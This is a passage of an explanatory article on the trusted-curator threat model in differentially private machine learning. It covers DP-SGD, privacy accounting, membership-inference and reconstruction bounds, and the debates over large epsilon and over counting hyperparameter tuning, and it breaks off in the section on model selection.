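# The trusted-curator threat model in differentially private machine learning

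## Who holds the data and who sees the model

Differentially private machine learning trains a model on personal data in a way that limits what the model reveals about any one person in the data. Most work assumes a *trusted curator*, a single organisation that holds everyone's raw records, runs the training itself and releases only the result. This arrangement is also called the "central model" or "trusted aggregator". The attacker is outside the organisation. They get the released model, can study it for as long as they like, and try to work out whose records were used to train it or what those records contained.

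A hospital with a million labelled chest scans might train a neural network to flag signs of disease, then post the network's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) on a public website for clinics elsewhere to use. The patients are the *data subjects*, the hospital is the *curator*, and the clinics are the *recipients*. Any recipient could be the attacker. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), a standard textbook, contrasts this with encryption, where a sender and a receiver cooperate to keep an eavesdropper out. A data release has no separate eavesdropper, so the hospital could not deny the attacker all information without denying it to the clinics as well.

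A model's weights can leak information about patients. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes direct from indirect leakage. In direct leakage, an outsider gets access to the data itself, which access control or encrypted computation can prevent. Indirect leakage happens through the model, and those protections don't prevent it. It is usually demonstrated with *membership inference*, an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples from their training set than on new ones. An attacker who has a copy of somebody's scan can therefore run it through the model, measure the error, and guess "member" if the error is below some threshold. If the hospital trained only on cancer patients, a correct guess of "member" reveals that person's diagnosis.

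### What "trusted" covers

Dwork and Roth assume a curator who is both "trusted and trustworthy". For the hospital, that comes to the following:

- It sees the raw data. Patients hand over their true records, with no noise or masking beforehand.
- It is honest. Its staff do not browse individual files or pass them to anyone.
- It runs the algorithm correctly. A bug that leaves out the noise would void the guarantee, and nobody could tell from the weights alone.
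- It keeps the data secure, along with everything the training produces on the way to the final model.
- It releases only what it said it would release. If a researcher at the hospital also publishes accuracy figures ward by ward, the guarantee on the weights does not extend to those figures.

The security assumption is the one that tends to bother people. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the central model assumes nobody can hack the server holding the data, and that differential privacy offers no protection if somebody does. One reader commented that assuming an unhackable server defeats the purpose of threat modelling. NIST replied that many of these assumptions will fail in practice, and that the guide states them openly so that people can check whether they are reasonable for a particular deployment.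 The assumptions listed above seem best read the same way, as conditions on the guarantee, and mathematics can't establish whether a given hospital meets them.

Trusting a curator allows more accurate results, because the hospital can compute on exact records and add noise only to the aggregate. This requires less noise than any arrangement in which patients protect their own data first. Alternatives include having each person randomise their own record before sending it (local differential privacy) and training inside hardware that its operator cannot look into (a trusted execution environment), but the central model remains the default in research.

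In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) assume a trusted curator who trains on sensitive data and then releases the model or offers it as a service. The attacker has the full weights, knows the training algorithm and may use any outside information, but cannot access the raw data or the intermediate states of training. They state that their threat model does not cover a compromised curator, exposed training states, or people who contribute more than one record.

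### From statistical databases to published weights

The trusted curator model predates private machine learning. It comes from a line of work on statistical databases that Dinur and Nissim began in 2003. The early papers dealt with releasing sums over the records with added noise. In 2006, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, extended the method to general queries and supplied the definition that became differential privacy. In this setting, a trusted server holds the data. When a user sends a query, the server computes the true answer, adds random noise and returns the noisy answer.

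Noise is needed because aggregate answers can still reveal information about one person. Dwork and Roth give the example of Mr. X, who is known to be in a medical database. An analyst could ask how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people *not named X* have it. Both questions concern large groups, but the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

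The amount of noise needed depends on the *sensitivity* of the question, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. For a count the sensitivity is 1, and Dwork and colleagues proved that noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε then suffices, where ε is the privacy parameter. At ε = 0.1 the reported count is off by 10 on average, however many patients the hospital has. That error may be a nuisance with a thousand patients but hardly matters with a million. Private training works much better on large datasets for the same reason.

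Publishing weights, unlike answering questions, happens only once. Dwork and Roth call this the non-interactive model, in which the curator has no further role after the release and could destroy the data. According to the 2006 paper, no single private release can serve every possible question unless the number of records is exponential in the number of bits per record, so a release has to suit some uses at the expense of others. A diagnostic network fits this constraint well enough because it is built for one task.

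The property was originally called "ε-indistinguishability"; Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) call it differential privacy in the journal version. The second parameter, δ, appeared in a companion paper, *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006). That paper's main purpose was to replace the trusted administrator with a protocol that the data holders run among themselves, so doubts about the curator date back to when the property was first defined.

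### The definition

Write M for a randomised training procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that are identical except for one record. Such datasets are *neighbours*. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in the training, and not from any assumption about the data or the attacker.

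Suppose D contains the scan of a patient called Maria and D′ does not. The attacker runs a test on the weights to infer whether Maria was a patient, and S is the set of weights for which the test returns yes. If the test returns yes 5% of the time for models trained without her scan, then at ε = 1 it can return yes at most 13.6% of the time (plus δ) for models trained with the scan, which gives the attacker only limited evidence. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, and the inequality by itself allows a test that is nearly always right.

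*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide by Google researchers, describes ε ≤ 1 as a strong formal guarantee and ε ≤ 10 as a reasonable level for many applications. It justifies the limit of 10 more by existing deployments and the limited success of known attacks in experiments than by the formal guarantee at that level.

Because the definition quantifies over every pair of neighbours and every S, the bound holds even if the attacker has all the other patients' records and Maria's own scan, and is unsure only whether her scan was in the training set. It also holds if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The attacker can still learn facts about people in general. If the model reveals that smokers run a high risk of lung disease, anyone who knows that Maria smokes can infer that she is at high risk, and could have done so even if her scan had not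 been in the training set.

The δ term allows for rare failures. In the worst case, it permits a procedure that exposes each record with probability δ, or nδ of n records on average. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n. For a million scans, δ = 10^-6 would allow one exposed scan on average in that worst case, which is too many. The Gaussian noise that private training normally uses fails more gradually. When the privacy loss exceeds the stated ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds.

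Papers also differ on what "except for one record" means, so comparing two published values of ε requires checking which definition each paper uses. One dataset may have a record *added or removed*, replaced with an empty placeholder (*zero-out*), or replaced with a different record (*replace-one*). A given ε means roughly the same thing under add-or-remove and zero-out. Replace-one amounts to a removal plus an addition, so ε = 4 under replace-one is comparable to ε = 2 under add-or-remove.

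Some rules follow from the definition, and the trusted-curator model depends on them heavily.

Under the *post-processing* property, no computation on the released weights can weaken the guarantee, provided it makes no further use of the hospital's records. To see why, let f be any such computation, S any set of results, and T the set of weights that f maps into S. Then "f gives a result in S" is the same event as "the weights are in T", and the inequality already covers T. A clinic can therefore compress the hospital's model, fine-tune it on its own patients, or attack it with methods that nobody has invented yet, and the same bound still holds for the hospital's patients.

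*Composition* describes how privacy loss accumulates over repeated uses of the same data. If the hospital releases several models trained on the same patients, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. Five yearly releases at ε = 2 give a combined ε of 10. Tighter theorems give a total ε that grows more slowly over many releases, but with a slightly larger δ. If the hospital instead splits its patients into separate groups and trains one model on each, every record enters only one model, and the combined ε is the largest of the individual values. Researchers disagree about which steps inside the hospital count as uses of the data, particularly comparing candidate models during tuning.

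*Group privacy* extends the guarantee from one record to several. An (ε, δ) guarantee for single records implies a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for any group of k records, so a guarantee that looks strong for one record can become meaningless as k grows.

### One scan or one patient

The guarantees above protect "a record", and the curator decides what counts as one. This choice is called the *unit of privacy*. If each scan is a record, the guarantee hides whether any particular scan was in the data. It is less effective at hiding whether a particular person was a patient, because that person may have had twenty scans.

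OpenDP, a project that develops software for differential privacy, illustrates the difference with taxi trips. A person-level guarantee prevents an attacker from learning whether somebody took any trips. A trip-level guarantee hides each trip but may reveal roughly how many that person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, switching from the person-level to the trip-level guarantee lets the curator publish the same statistics with a tenth of the noise. The reported ε stays the same, but frequent passengers get much less protection.

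Ponomareva and colleagues work out how a privacy guarantee for single examples converts to one for a person. Suppose each person contributes at most 20 examples, and training satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10^-24 for single examples. For the person, ε becomes 20 × 2 = 40, and δ becomes 20 · e^40 · 10^-24, or about 4.7 × 10^-6.

The final δ is acceptably small only because the starting δ was extremely small. With a more ordinary starting δ of 10^-7, the same formula gives a final δ in the hundreds of billions, and a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. Dwork and Roth state a slightly tighter version of the rule, with e^((k−1)ε) in place of e^(kε), which lowers the final δ in the example to about 6.4 × 10^-7. The tighter version does not improve ε. At ε = 40, the factor e^ε is about 2 × 10^17, so any protection Maria has in that case does not come from the theorem.

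Ponomareva and colleagues suggest two better options than converting a per-scan guarantee to a per-patient one afterwards. The hospital can cap the number of scans per patient at one or two, or it can treat all of a patient's scans as one record and limit their combined influence during training. Both options require knowing which records belong to whom, as the hospital does. A company scraping text from the web often lacks this information. Text raises a further problem because a "record" may be just a stretch of 32 or 128 tokens (word fragments), a length that engineers originally chose for model performance.

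### One step of private training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples the computer works out a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the error, and moves them a little that way. *DP-SGD*, the most common private training method, alters this procedure so that no single record can have a visible effect on it. In the version that Abadi and colleagues developed for deep networks in 2016, one step goes like this:

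1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters with probability q = B/N, where B is the intended batch size. With a million scans and B = 5,000, each scan has a 0.5% chance.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for every scan in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
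4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and move the weights by the result times the learning rate.

Without clipping, an unusual scan can produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide reliably. After clipping, adding or removing one scan changes the sum by at most C. The *noise multiplier* σ gives the size of the noise as a multiple of C. The noise mostly hides details peculiar to one scan, but a pattern common to thousands of scans adds up across the batch and remains detectable.

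This argument requires each record to affect only its own gradient, which is not the case for some training objectives. Li and colleagues discuss contrastive learning, where the model compares every example with all the others in the batch, so one extra record changes every gradient. With a batch of B examples, the sum can then change by as much as (2B + 1)C. For a batch of 5,000, that is 10,001C, and a curator who had set the noise for a change of C would claim a guarantee that the training did not have. Li and colleagues address this by splitting the batch into small groups, comparing examples only within a group, and clipping group by group.

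Each step costs some privacy, and a piece of software called an *accountant* adds up the total. The result depends on three settings:

- More noise (a larger σ) lowers ε.
- A higher sampling rate q raises ε. An attacker does not know which steps used Maria's scan, and the less often it takes part, the more this uncertainty protects her.
- More steps raise ε, though in the better analyses only about as fast as the square root of their number.

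The clipping length C does not enter separately, because the noise scales with it.

Ponomareva and colleagues give figures that match the hospital's exactly: a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-6. That δ equals 1/n, the limit of what they recommend. They compare two accounting methods, one using Rényi differential privacy and a newer one that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss.

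| Training length | Steps | ε, Rényi accounting | ε, privacy-loss-distribution accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over the data | 200 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| 100 passes | 20,000 | 4.95 | 4.62 |

A hundred times as much training raises ε about fourfold by one method and eightfold by the other, whereas adding up a hundred budgets of 0.59 would give 59. The two ε columns describe the same training runs and weights and differ only in the proof used. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on what can leak, and a better proof can lower it without changing the model.

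A larger batch raises q, which weakens privacy, but it also spreads the noise over more scans, so the hospital can use a larger σ. Ponomareva and colleagues find that this trade-off is usually worthwhile if there is enough computing power.

Private training lowers accuracy, especially when data are scarce relative to the size of the network. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the best private result cited in a 2023 paper for a network trained without extra data was 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 76.8% for the same network trained without privacy. Starting from a model already trained on public images narrows the gap considerably, and the hospital would very likely do that.

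### Six places an attacker might look

Producing a trained model takes many steps, and an attacker could in principle observe any of them. Ponomareva and colleagues list six points of access. The last two columns below show how the trusted-curator assumptions and the standard DP-SGD analysis apply to the hospital.

| Point of access | At the hospital | Does the model assume the attacker sees it? | Does the DP-SGD guarantee cover it? |
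|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Patient files, original scans | No | No |
| Training set | Cleaned and labelled scans | No | No |
| Individual gradients | One scan's gradient, before noise | No | No |
| Intermediate models and aggregated gradients | Saved checkpoints, noised batch gradients | No | Yes |
| Final weights | The file on the website | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions | Answers from an online diagnosis tool | Yes | Yes |

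The trusted-curator boundary, or *release boundary*, lies between the intermediate models and the final weights. Ordinary security is the main defence for everything above it in the table, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend limiting access to a few trusted administrators and engineers. Below it, the hospital has deliberately given up control, so protection depends on differential privacy. Predictions need no separate treatment because anyone can compute them from the weights, and post-processing a differentially private output does not weaken its guarantee. This guarantee covers only the people in the training data. A new patient whose scan goes through the diagnosis tool gets no protection from it, and the tool's answer may well reveal something about that scan.

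As the table shows, the guarantee begins one row before the boundary. The standard analysis of DP-SGD treats the whole sequence of noised gradients as the output, so the hospital could publish every checkpoint without increasing ε. It normally publishes only the last one, so the ε it reports bounds the privacy loss against an attacker who sees more than the real one does. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls an attacker with access to the checkpoints "full state" and one with only the final weights "hidden state", and treats the hidden-state setting as closer to practice.

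The extra row covers only noised quantities. The hospital must still keep secret the gradient of each scan and the list of which scans went into each batch. The list matters because the privacy accountant reports a smaller ε on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know which scans were sampled. Engineers routinely log both when they debug a training run. If such a log leaked, the ε published with the model would no longer describe what the attacker could learn.

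## The view that protecting the released model is enough

One argument for protecting only the published weights is that they are much easier to reach than the training data. Anyone can download the hospital's model, but a stranger can read its patient files only by breaking in or finding a corrupt employee. The hospital needs those files to treat people, so it has to guard them whether or not it ever trains a model. It can do this with familiar tools such as passwords, access logs, encryption, and disciplinary action against staff who snoop. It can also fix weaknesses in these protections when it discovers them, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

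The tutorial *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* uses the example of film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition. Some of the people in the dataset had posted ratings publicly on the Internet Movie Database. Researchers linked the two sets of ratings, which could expose what those people had rated only on Netflix. Netflix took the dataset down, but it is hard to be sure that every copy is gone.

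That attack relied on outside information, and a curator can rarely predict what an attacker will know. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites et al., 2026) studies attackers who see only published averages and try to infer whether a given person's record was included. The usual attacks treat a person's attributes as independent. When the attacker was also told how the attributes depend on one another (income on age and occupation, for example), the attack outperformed the usual ones on five standard test populations. This information may not be hard to get. A 2025 breach at Columbia University exposed data on more than 870,000 applicants, and whoever holds that data could learn how applicants' attributes are related and use this to attack other universities' admissions statistics.

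If the hospital had tested a defence only against the older attacks, the defence would have looked safer than it was. A differential privacy (DP) proof already allows for any side information and unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need to be revised when attackers learn more, though how much it protects Maria depends on ε.

### What ε allows an attacker to conclude

Suppose an attacker has Maria's scan and the hospital's weights and wants to know whether she was a patient. This is a hypothesis test of whether the hospital trained with her scan or without it. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is how often the attacker answers "member" when her scan was not in the training data, and the *true positive rate* (TPR) is how often the attacker gives that answer when it was.

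As before, let S be the set of weights for which the attack answers "member", D the data with Maria's scan and D′ the data without it. The TPR is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so the definition of DP gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

A randomized attack is a mixture of such fixed rules, so the limit holds for it too. Applying the definition to the "non-member" set, with the datasets swapped, gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters when ε is large and the first limit exceeds 100%.

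If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, a "member" answer is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely if Maria's scan was in the data as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds can rise by at most that factor. An attacker who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) could reach at most 88% (7.4 to 1). At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and the same attacker could reach 99.97%.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
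|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 2, an attacker with no particular reason to suspect that Maria was a patient will still think it unlikely after seeing the model. At ε = 8, the theorem does not rule out an attack that identifies nearly every patient with few false alarms. Many deployed systems use an ε of about 8.

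The table overstates the risk from DP-SGD because it gives the limits for the leakiest procedure that could satisfy a given ε. Procedures that add Gaussian noise, as DP-SGD does, leak much less. The *trade-off curve*, written f, describes the risk more fully by giving the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attack can reach at each FPR. A single pair of ε and δ gives only a loose bound on this curve. For example, if a single release has just enough Gaussian noise to satisfy ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5, an attacker can reach at most about 80% accuracy on an even-odds guess, whereas the bound from ε and δ alone would allow 99.97%.

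### Guessing what a record contains

In the attack described so far, the attacker has Maria's record and only wants to know whether the hospital used it. Another attacker might want to learn something in her record (*attribute inference*) or recover all of it (*reconstruction*).

Say there is a four-digit code in Maria's file, and the attacker's chance of guessing it without the model is 1 in 10,000. If the hospital trained without her file, the weights would contain nothing about the code and the chance would stay at 1 in 10,000. Adding her file can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess, by at most e^ε, plus δ. Therefore

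success ≤ e^ε · baseline + δ,

where the baseline is the attacker's best chance without the model. At ε = 2 the chance of getting the code rises to at most 0.07%. At ε = 8 it could be 30%.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) proves a sharper version of the bound from the trade-off curve *f*: success ≤ 1 − *f*(baseline). The attacker in the proof knows the training algorithm and every record except the target's, and has some prior idea of what that record looks like. The same formula covers attribute inference, reconstruction, and *singling out*, which means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. Earlier work used a separate, looser bound for each.

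Unlike the membership bound, this one accounts for how hard the guess was to begin with. A random ten-digit number has a baseline of 1 in 10 billion. Even at ε = 8, the e^ε term comes to only about 3 in 10 million, less than a δ of 10^-6 would add. An ε that guarantees almost nothing about membership can therefore still make recovery of a long random string very unlikely. The bound is weaker for a chest scan, because an attacker who knows what chests look like already has a decent chance of reconstructing it approximately.

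Kulynych and colleagues applied their result to the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10^-10. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful earlier method gives 73 points and theirs gives 52, in each case for the worst possible baseline. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, they put the gain below 0.001 points. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who answers "healthy" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time and has almost nothing left to gain. They warn that a curator could choose a convenient baseline to make a release look safe, and they suggest using the worst case for public models.

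A tighter bound also lets the curator add less noise for the same protection. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of text, they allowed reconstruction to become at most 15 percentage points more likely. Their analysis calculated the required noise more exactly than the older one, which raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70% with the same training method.

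### Attackers who plant records

An attacker who knows the other records may also be able to add to them. If the hospital accepts scans from outside clinics, the attacker could submit some, a tactic known as *poisoning*. To expose Maria, they might submit near-copies of her scan with the wrong diagnosis, so that her correctly labelled scan stands out and has more influence on the model.

The guarantee covers this attack. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including a pair in which the attacker wrote every record but one. In the extreme case, the attacker plants 999,999 scans alongside Maria's and watches every training step. They can work out what their own scans contributed to the gradient sum and subtract it, which leaves Maria's gradient, clipped to length C or less, plus the same Gaussian noise as before. Kulynych and colleagues make the general point that a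 bound which holds against someone who knows all the other records also holds against someone who chose them.

The argument compares training with and without Maria's scan while the planted records stay fixed. It covers only what the model reveals about her, not poisoning that aims to make the diagnoses wrong. Planted records can't push the leak past the limit, but they may push it closer. At ε = 2 that makes little difference. At ε = 8 the limit is so high that a curator is relying on attackers falling well short of it, and poisoning might help them get closer.

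### Attacks on models trained with and without DP

Researchers usually report the TPR at a low FPR, often 1% or 0.1%, because it shows how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Another common measure is the *AUC*, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for an attack that does no better than chance.

*DIME* (2026) introduces an attack that tests whether an image was used to train a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to generate images by removing noise from pictures. The attack feeds the model slightly altered copies of the image, then measures how well the model recovers the original and how much its output changes from copy to copy. The second measurement helps avoid mistaking an image for a training image when it only closely resembles several of them. On a model trained without DP on CIFAR-10, a standard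 set of small photographs, the attack identified 47% of training images at a 1% false positive rate, using 11 queries. The best earlier attack identified about 17%.

The DP test used four versions of the same face generator, trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, one without DP and the others at ε = 1, 4 and 10. No celebrity appeared among both the members and the non-members. Without DP, five attacks identified between 10.2% and 22.4% of members at 1% FPR. With DP, none identified more than 1.8%, and every AUC fell between 0.48 and 0.53.

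At ε = 1 the theorem allows at most 2.7%, so the attacks had to fail. At ε = 10 it allows nearly anything, yet the attacks failed just as badly, and results did not differ consistently between the three settings. *DIME* calls DP-SGD a "complete defense", but five attacks and 1,000 images are too little evidence for that claim. The generator may also leak little because it learned little from so few images with so much noise.

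This possibility turned out to matter in a 2025 red-team exercise run by NIST. Participants attacked models that predict the coat colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The setting was federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and share only models, and the attacker was the central server working with one of the parties. The winner in two of the three privacy tiers described the results: de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, combined seven simple attacks with the model's error on each record, and compared this ensemble with a version of LiRA, a leading attack that here used only the error. The closest match to the hospital's situation is a test on one party's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members:

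| Training | Members caught by the ensemble, 1% FPR | Members caught by LiRA, 1% FPR | Model accuracy in a separate simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 46% | 92% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 31% | 0% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

Each member changes the rate by almost 8 percentage points, so the exact rates aren't very informative. The last column matters more. Random guessing among the four colours would be right about 25% of the time, so the model was close to useless at ε = 10, and it isn't much of an achievement that it revealed little about its training data. The cause was probably the tiny dataset. With a million scans, the hospital would have to give up much less accuracy for privacy.

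The results for language models are less clear-cut. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model, by four methods on a range of datasets. Their strongest attack also trains a *shadow model*, which imitates the target, on similar data. On text unlike Pythia's original training data, the attack's average AUC was 0.98 without DP, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.61 at ε = 0.1. On text similar to that data, it was 1.00, 0.78 and 0.64.

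The scores at ε = 0.1 are too high. If δ is ignored, that guarantee limits the AUC to 0.525, so either the training fell short of its stated ε or the attack detected something besides membership. Possible causes include differences between the member and non-member texts, and reporting the best score from a search over attack settings. A simpler attack in the same benchmark scored 0.50 to 0.52 at ε = 0.1, which is within the limit. The 0.73 and 0.78 shouldn't be taken at face value, but the finding that both attacks became much weaker between no DP and ε = 8 looks reliable.

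Marek and colleagues also found that models trained by different methods can differ a lot in how well they resist a real attack, even with the same reported ε. At ε = 8, on the unfamiliar text, retraining only the model's last layer gave an average AUC of 0.87, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave 0.64. Google found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, a language model it trained with DP from the start, though the model's DP guarantee covers stretches of text, not people.

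### A dispute over how much the attacks matter

Some privacy researchers think that membership inference is mostly a laboratory problem. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 prominent attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. In their view an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets all of these conditions:

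- The data allow a sensitive disclosure. This requires that the training set cover the whole population, that no two people match on what the attacker knows but differ on the secret, and that the attacker's knowledge be plausible.
- The model doesn't overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above its accuracy on new data. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to check, 10 passed.
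- The model is good enough that somebody would deploy it, with accuracy within 5% of the best known. Of 50 combinations, 12 passed.
- At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members, when only one candidate in ten is. Of the 61 combinations, 16 passed.
- The attack is affordable. Eight of the 13 attacks were expensive, and LiRA in its usual form needs 32 to 256 shadow models.

No attack met even the last four conditions together. One attack on a set of handwritten digits came close, but it identified a single member and needed 50 extra models. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost to DP is "disproportionate and unwarranted", particularly in medicine, where a drop of 1% can have serious consequences. They would prefer curators to prevent overfitting and train on only a sample of the population.

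Supporters of this view are right that the reliability of a membership inference attack depends on the proportion of members among the candidates. Suppose an attack flags 7.3% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If the two groups are the same size, 98.65% of the candidates it flags are members. If only one candidate in ten is a member, that falls to 89%. Many papers report only the figure for groups of equal size.

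The condition about disclosure is less convincing. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if the data cover only part of the population, a matching record could always belong to somebody else, and if the data cover everybody, membership is no secret. This argument works against an attacker who knows Maria's age and postcode, but not against one who has her scan, because nobody else has the same scan. If a dataset contains only cancer patients, membership also reveals a cancer diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership of such a dataset can violate privacy, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

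The computation needed for attacks is also falling. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that requires no training and only two forward passes (runs of a model on an input) per query. Against GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles without DP, it detected 82.6% of members when training had updated all the weights, but only 1.5% with LoRA. The review leaves generative models such as GPT-2 for later, but notes that they have been shown to memorise and leak training data.

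Before the review appeared, defenders of DP had already made a more basic objection, that these averages measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. In a large enough dataset, it passes every population-wide test even though it gives that person no privacy.

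Ordinary models behave a little like this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, to measure the risk to each image separately. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA's true positive rate was 4% across all images and 99.9% for the most vulnerable one. The vulnerable images tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land. Even if only one candidate in ten were a member, the attack would be right about 99% of the time when it labelled the most vulnerable image a member, above the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. In the hospital's data, the equivalent is a patient with a rare disease, who may have the most to lose. Preventing overfitting reduces the average risk but doesn't necessarily help that patient, whereas a DP guarantee applies to every record.

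Aerni and colleagues also tested five defences that have no privacy proofs. They tailored an attack to each defence and aimed it at the kind of record the defence protected worst. The leakage was about ten times larger than standard tests had suggested. DP-SGD protected better than all five at similar accuracy, but they had set its noise so low that the formal guarantee was meaningless. They note that very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 currently requires ε above 10^8. These results support using DP-SGD as a practical defence, but a curator who uses it with so little noise cannot rely on its proof.

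Both camps cite the same test in the EU's data protection rules, which is based on the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use. Jebreel and colleagues cite it to dismiss expensive attacks, while *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) cites it in favour of counting how many people an attack can identify with confidence. Cost is a fair consideration for a model behind a metered service, but it seems a weaker one for weights on a public website, where an attacker can train the shadow models once and then test as many people as they like.

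### Why large values of ε often hold up

In experiments, models trained with ε around 8 or 10 have repeatedly resisted known attacks, although the worst-case theorem guarantees very little at that level. This is partly because a single ε describes less of the privacy guarantee than the full trade-off curve does. Another reason may be that the standard analysis assumes the attacker sees every intermediate model, while real attackers see only the last one.

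The DP guarantee holds even against an attacker who has every record except the target's. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a weaker attacker, who has a list of 2n people and knows only that a random n of them are in the data. This attacker's uncertainty about everyone else acts as extra noise. For one standard DP method, which picks an output at random from a list and favours those that fit the data well, they found datasets on which the effective ε was 75 times smaller than the formal one. A formal ε of 7.5 then becomes an effective ε of 0.1, and the attacker's best accuracy in guessing whether someone is in the data, when the odds are even, drops from 99.9% to 52.5%.

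The improvement depends on the dataset. In their simulations it shrank as the data became more spread out, because outliers are easier to spot. They also proved that a procedure can satisfy their weaker definition with a small parameter and still have no finite ε. Their assumption also fails if the attacker planted many of the records or works at a clinic that supplied them. The simulations used a simple averaging problem, so the factor of 75 can't be carried over to a neural network.

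Failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety because a different attack may succeed on the same model. In the soybean results at ε = 200, LiRA identified none of the 13 members at 1% FPR, but the ensemble identified four. *Stolen Memories* (2019) had already warned, after testing an attack that uses a model's internal workings, that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

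## The view that every use of the private data must be counted

The hospital's engineers don't know in advance which learning rate works best, how tightly to clip the gradients or how many layers the network needs. Choosing these settings, called *hyperparameters*, is part of *model selection*. The engineers train many candidate networks with different settings, compare them and publish the best. Privacy researchers disagree about whether the published ε has to cover the discarded candidates too.

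At the hospital's earlier settings, one pass over the data gives ε = 0.59 and 100 passes give 4.62. Suppose the hospital tries 100 settings, trains for one pass with each, compares the results on public images and releases the best model. It could report 0.59, the ε of the run that produced the released weights. But Ponomareva and colleagues explain that an accountant can count every tuning run as an extra pass over the data, which brings the total to 4.62. The smaller figure would apply only if the hospital had trained once with settings fixed beforehand.

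Most papers report the smaller figure. In *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021), Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues found that most earlier work on private learning left out the privacy loss from tuning. This included the 2016 DP-SGD paper by Abadi and colleagues, although its appendix proposed a way to count the trials. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) still describes the privacy loss from tuning as "often totally ignored".

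### The case for counting only the final run

The attacker gets the weights of only one of the hospital's 100 models. The other 99 stay on the hospital's servers, which also hold far more sensitive patient files and which the trusted-curator threat model already assumes are secure. The figure of 4.62 would hold even if the hospital published all 100 models, so it probably overstates the leak from publishing one.

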